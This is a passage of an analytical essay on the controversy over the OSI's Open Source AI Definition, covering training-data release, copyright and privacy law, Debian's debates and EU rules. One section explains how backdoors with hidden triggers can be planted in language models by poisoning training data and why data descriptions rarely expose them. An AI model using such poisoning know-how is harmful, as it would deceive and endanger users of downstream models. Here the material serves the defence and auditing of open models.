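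She was right that both sides accept the four freedoms. But Sam Johnston, who had recounted the workgroup votes, argued on the OSI's forum before the board's vote that the freedoms depend on the data. If developers can withhold it, Johnston wrote, people will have fewer opportunities to study, modify and share existing models. On that view, a system without its data fails the principles, and the list of required components is more than a detail of implementation. The Definition supports his argument by making access to the preferred form for modification a precondition of the freedoms, so people who disagree about what that form is also disagree about whether users have the freedoms. Chestek's distinction doesn't answer this argument, though Johnston still has to show that the data is part of that form.

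Readers of Brockmeier's article argued over the remark too. Ian Kelling found it "friendly sounding" but "rather nasty", because it lumped the critics together and implied that nobody needed to take them very seriously. He also complained that the directors had not addressed the substance of the criticism. NYKevin did not see that meaning in the remark and took Chestek to be saying that everyone agrees some commercial products, such as OpenAI's, should not be called open source. That claim is fair but leaves out the people who were angry with the OSI.

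The last question was about companies that call their products open when they are not. Chestek said the OSI relied on its community to shame them, which she called "probably the most powerful" remedy, and she expected the same to work for AI. She said that if a system limited commercial use, "that's just not open source", and nobody needed to "get into the weeds" of whether the developer had provided all the information about the data.

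Supporters and critics of the Definition can both apply this quick test, but it can't settle the harder cases. For example, Mistral released its Mixtral model under a permissive licence that allows commercial use, but the OSI's reviewers still failed it for missing components.

Chestek did not explain at the session why a description of the data should be enough. Thierry Carrez, another director, pointed out that few organisations can afford to rebuild a large model. Chestek is not publicly known to have defended data information directly, either at that session or since leaving the board in March 2025. The latest posts that ooh.directory lists from her intellectual property blog, *Property, intangible®*, are about photographers' rights and the Supreme Court's decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, but the listing is incomplete and stops in 2023.

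## The dispute over releasing training data

Most critics of the Definition object to the clause that lets a developer describe its training data without releasing it. Their reasons differ, and the OSI answers some of them better than others.

### Whether the data is the source code

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, regards the training data as the source code of an AI system. He told Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, that the OSI should have published a procedure for applying the old definition to AI. Tom Callaway, an open-source strategist at Amazon Web Services, also objected to the data rule, writing that the new definition "damages every established understanding" of what open source is.

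Mo Zhou is a developer at Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system and whose guidelines the OSI adapted into the Open Source Definition. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, Zhou gave the example of a model that starts inserting advertisements into its replies. If an ordinary program did this, a user could delete the code for the advertisements and recompile it. Zhou argued that without the training data, only the original developer could find the cause and fix the model.

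Thierry Carrez, the OSI director, replied that rebuilding a model is not a realistic goal for open-source AI if only a handful of companies and governments can afford to do it. He added that people were finding cheaper ways to fine-tune and patch models, as Brockmeier reported.

Zhou's example overstates the problem. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new language or a specialised task, and fine-tuning this model on replies without advertisements would stop most of the advertisements. But the model may still advertise in situations that the new examples did not cover, and the engineer needs the original data to find the documents that caused this and retrain the model without them.

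Cost is also a weaker argument against releasing training data when the model is small. One reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that people can rebuild some small models on ordinary hardware, and another noted that few people had computers or compilers when free software began. Even a university that could not afford to retrain a large model could search the model's training data.

The OSI also faces a complaint from the opposite side, which Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, listed in his slides for *What is Open Source AI* (2025). Some people think the Definition is too strict in requiring training code, because developers have made thousands of variants of Meta's Llama models without Meta's training code. If the preferred form for modification is whatever people need for further training, they are right, and the data information is unnecessary too. The OSI requires both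 the code and the data information because it wants outsiders to be able to build a substantially equivalent system, and for that purpose the training data matters at least as much as the code.

Perens later added a less convincing argument. He told FOSS Force (2025) that if an AI remembers a conversation, its user becomes an open-source contributor, and that many users would rather keep their conversations private. This argument holds only if the developer trains the model on the conversations. A chatbot can instead store memories as text, separately from the parameters, and its developer can then publish the model without them.

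### The legal case against mandatory release

The OSI's best argument is a legal one that Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament and GitHub's director of developer policy, made during the drafting. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and sells an AI coding assistant, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Open-source programmers normally own their code or have a licence to pass it on, but AI developers usually have no such rights in their training data. The EU, Japan and Singapore nevertheless allow them to copy protected works for training under certain conditions. In the EU, copyright owners can opt out unless the training is for scientific research. Reda writes in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* that these exceptions cover copying the works but not putting them online for others.

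He imagined a model trained on public web text whose owner had reserved all rights but had not opted out. The developer could lawfully copy the text, train on it, and publish a record of the version used, the retrieval date and the processing steps. A second developer could then lawfully copy the same pages, but neither could republish the text. A rule requiring publication of training data would therefore stop open-source developers from using a legal permission that their closed competitors could still use.

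Limiting the training data to public domain works, which have no copyright, would not fully solve this, because countries disagree about which works those are. Texts by US government employees are free of copyright in the United States but not elsewhere. The first version of Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the US but still protected in Germany, which Reda traced to an 1892 treaty. A developer who makes a copy has to follow the law where the copying happens, but one who publishes a dataset online has to follow the law everywhere people can download it.

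Privacy law is another obstacle. The Open Source Initiative noted in its 2025 report that patients may agree to let a hospital use their records to develop a medical model but not to let anyone publish them.

Reda shows that mandatory release would rule out a great deal of useful data, but not that users can do without that data. If a program depends on a component that the law forbids its programmer to share, people usually say that the program isn't open source, not that the component was never source code. The approved text also excuses developers from releasing data that they could lawfully share, and Reda's argument doesn't justify that exemption.

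### Whether the OSI acted too soon

Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy objected to the timing as much as to the content. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kuhn, 2024), he pointed out that programmers had used free software widely for at least twelve years before anyone published the Open Source Definition. The OSI had only a few language models to examine, and it refused to publish a definition that none of them could meet. Kuhn thought this biased the OSI towards accepting whatever the first companies in the field had done. He also complained that the OSI had left out the novelists, painters and musicians whose work the models learn from.

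Kuhn wanted the OSI to call the text "recommendations". He expected that once organisations relied on version 1.0, the OSI would find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems no longer qualified. He believed freely licensed training data was the ideal, but didn't know whether it was the only way to respect users' rights, and thought finding a reasonable answer would take at least a decade.

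In Raleigh, the OSI's directors answered the complaint about timing. Sayeed Choudhury said that regulators were already using the term "open-source AI" without defining it. Gaël Blondelle said that companies were applying "open source" to products that clearly were not, and that the OSI would have lost ground on its original definition if it had not acted.

Kuhn's charge about first movers is only partly right. The leading commercial models of the time, including Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral, failed the OSI's review, while most of the systems that passed came from non-profit or research groups. The directors explained why the OSI had to say something in 2024, but not why it had to publish a definition.

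Later events have not helped the directors' case much. Meta publicly rejected the Definition. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), the European think tank Open Future took this as a sign that the standard was putting pressure on companies. Perens drew the opposite conclusion, telling FOSS Force that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI's authority and that the OSI still complained of misuse in its own anniversary report. In its 2025 report, the OSI does say that many people still use "open source AI" to mean open weights.

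The EU also set its own criteria for open-source AI. Open Future had noted that the AI Act's description of open-source AI does not require public training data. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which general-purpose models qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify. The developer need not release its training code or data, although the Act separately requires developers of both open and closed models to publish a summary of the training content.

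A model such as Mixtral, which has a permissive licence but is missing components, could therefore count as open source under EU law but not under the OSI's definition. EU regulators did write their own definition, as the organisations that pressed the OSI to hurry in 2023 had feared.

### Backdoors and unlawful material

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Someone can plant one by poisoning the training data, which means slipping doctored examples into it. Zhou planned to put a backdoor into a toy model using a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and then ask people who accept parameters as the preferred form for modification to repair the model by editing its parameters. Zhou worried that a model shipped by Debian could carry a security flaw to the many systems based on Debian.

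Sam Johnston told Cassel that open data would let users confirm that a model was not trained on proprietary works and let minorities check it for bias.

The OSI replies that data information lets developers who build on a model check for these problems. Its 2025 report lists poisoning, copyright, privacy and bias among the risks they could assess. This is a fair answer when the problem is with a whole source. For example, if a developer discloses that it used a library of pirated books, others can see the problem without having the books.

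A description of the training data is a poor safeguard against data poisoning. An attacker would hide a few doctored pages among millions of harmless ones, and an accurate description of the whole collection would not reveal them. A list of web addresses helps only if the pages are still online and unchanged. A dishonest developer could also leave the suspicious source out of the description.

Full data release would let outsiders search for doctored pages and would make honest mistakes and outside attacks easier to find. It would be less help against a dishonest developer, because users would have to trust that the published files were the ones the developer had used. Retraining the model would be the obvious check, but the Open Source Initiative says in its FAQ that even a system's creators find training hard to repeat reliably.

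### Compromises between description and full release

The simplest compromise is to require the training datasets but accept data that anyone can access, even without an open licence. A developer on an AI project for Kwaai, a volunteer research lab, proposed this in October 2024 in the forum thread *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*. The main example was Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages whose publisher doesn't own the copyright in them. The developer was willing to make the concession temporary, and compared it with Debian's decision in 2022 to allow proprietary firmware in its installer after resisting for twenty years.

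Under the rule, the company with the discharge-letter model could keep the 25 million web pages but would have to drop the paid news archive and the hospital letters or stop calling the model open source. The compromise therefore solves much of the copyright problem but excludes the medical systems that the OSI most wanted to include.

Another participant in the thread had proposed something similar but warned that Debian still could not host the data, even in its section for non-free software. Permission to read a page does not include permission to distribute copies. A third participant replied that Japanese law had allowed training on such material since 2009. That helps someone training a model in Japan, but not an archive that wants to distribute the data.

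Maffulli presented what amounts to a different compromise as the existing rule. His summary of the Definition's requirements in *Data is the key to Open Source AI* (2025) included "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)". The FAQ similarly includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form for modification. The approved text is weaker than both because it never requires a developer to release a dataset.

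The OSI could settle part of the dispute by putting Maffulli's wording into the Definition. Developers could then withhold only the training data they cannot legally share, which is all that Reda's argument supports. Critics would still object to the exception, and somebody would have to decide what "legally impossible" means when countries' laws differ.

Open Future preferred a standard with several levels, like the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. Data sharing is one of the main differences between that framework's three levels. As an alternative, Open Future suggested keeping the term "open source" for systems with open data and finding another name for the rest. The OSI rejected levels because it wants a clear line between systems that qualify and those that don't.

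The Free Software Foundation takes a stricter position. It won't call a machine-learning application free unless the training data and the scripts that process it also give users the four freedoms. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records. In that case it would call the application non-free but say that using it could be "ethically excusable" for a vital job such as diagnosing disease. This is more consistent than the OSI's position because it separates whether a system is free from whether anyone should use it, but it means that a hospital's model trained on withheld medical records could never be called free.

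The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed group that sets a standard for freely usable technology, welcomed the Definition and said it would build on it. But Cassel reported that in late 2024 the Alliance proposed to keep requiring open training data in its own standard. The OSI states in its FAQ that other organisations may add requirements to its minimum.

### Testing the claim about a niche

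The OSI predicts in its FAQ that requiring developers to release all training data would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche. Developers can test this prediction by training models on data they publish. The results depend on whether "open data" means data the developer has released or data whose owners have all licensed it for reuse.

Models trained on released data have become fairly capable. In October 2024, the chipmaker AMD announced models with one billion parameters and published the details of their training. In March 2025, Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B, a much larger model with 32 billion parameters, and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a group of academic tests. But much of OLMo's training text comes from web pages whose copyright Ai2 doesn't own. The OSI called OLMo's datasets open in its 2025 report, yet publishing them carries the legal risk that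 Reda described.

Openly licensed data is more limiting. In November 2024 the French company Pleias released a collection of more than two trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and said that all of it was permissively licensed. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, called Comma. They performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar computing power. That was a good result for the data, but Llama 2 was almost two years old by then, and the best small models had improved a lot by training on far more text.

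The prediction was too pessimistic about released data, which can support capable general-purpose models. It was more accurate about openly licensed data, although Comma shows that a niche limited to such data would include useful language models. The OSI is right about medical records and other private data, because progress with public text does not give anyone permission to publish a patient's file.

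A strict rule might also lead developers to release some of the data they could share but currently don't. Open Future thought this depended on how much of that data there is. If there is little, the rule would mostly exclude models. Nobody has measured the amount, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

### Debian's undecided question

Debian has never voted on the Definition. Individual developers had rejected it by 2024, when Johnston told Cassel that Debian itself had done so. Zhou tried to get a vote on the underlying question in April 2025. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records the proposal, which eight other developers sponsored. The proposal would have barred AI models from the main section of Debian's archive if their developers had withheld the original training data or training program, whatever the licence. It left open whether Debian could put such models in its non-free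 section.

One developer, Ian Jackson, thought the rule would require putting the training data itself in Debian's main archive, according to geofft (2025) in a comment on *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*. In February, Stefano Zacchiroli, who had cast many of the negative votes in the OSI's workgroup, had replied to an earlier draft by asking where Debian would store such large datasets and whether it could point to outside hosts instead. Storage is a practical problem for any rule that requires full data release, even when the law allows it.

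Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" to vote. Supporters of other positions had not had time to write their own options, and nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Hartman then withdrew a rival proposal in *Withdrawing my option* (2025) and apologised to Zhou for the community not being ready.

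In August 2026, Debian voted on whether its contributors may use AI tools. The winning option neither endorses nor bans them and holds contributors responsible for what they submit. It beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). The vote did not address whether a model without its training data is free software.

### Plans for a new version

Maffulli's slides from January 2025 included a timetable for revising the Definition. A working group would collect the major problems that year, and the OSI would fix them by the last quarter of 2026. *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a session at All Things Open in the autumn of 2025, promised news of recommendations to the board for an updated version.

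The timetable has slipped. Maffulli has left, and Duane O'Brien is now executive director, according to the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the OSI was still reporting on the first of its small meetings, and on 1 December its website still listed version 1.0 of the definition.
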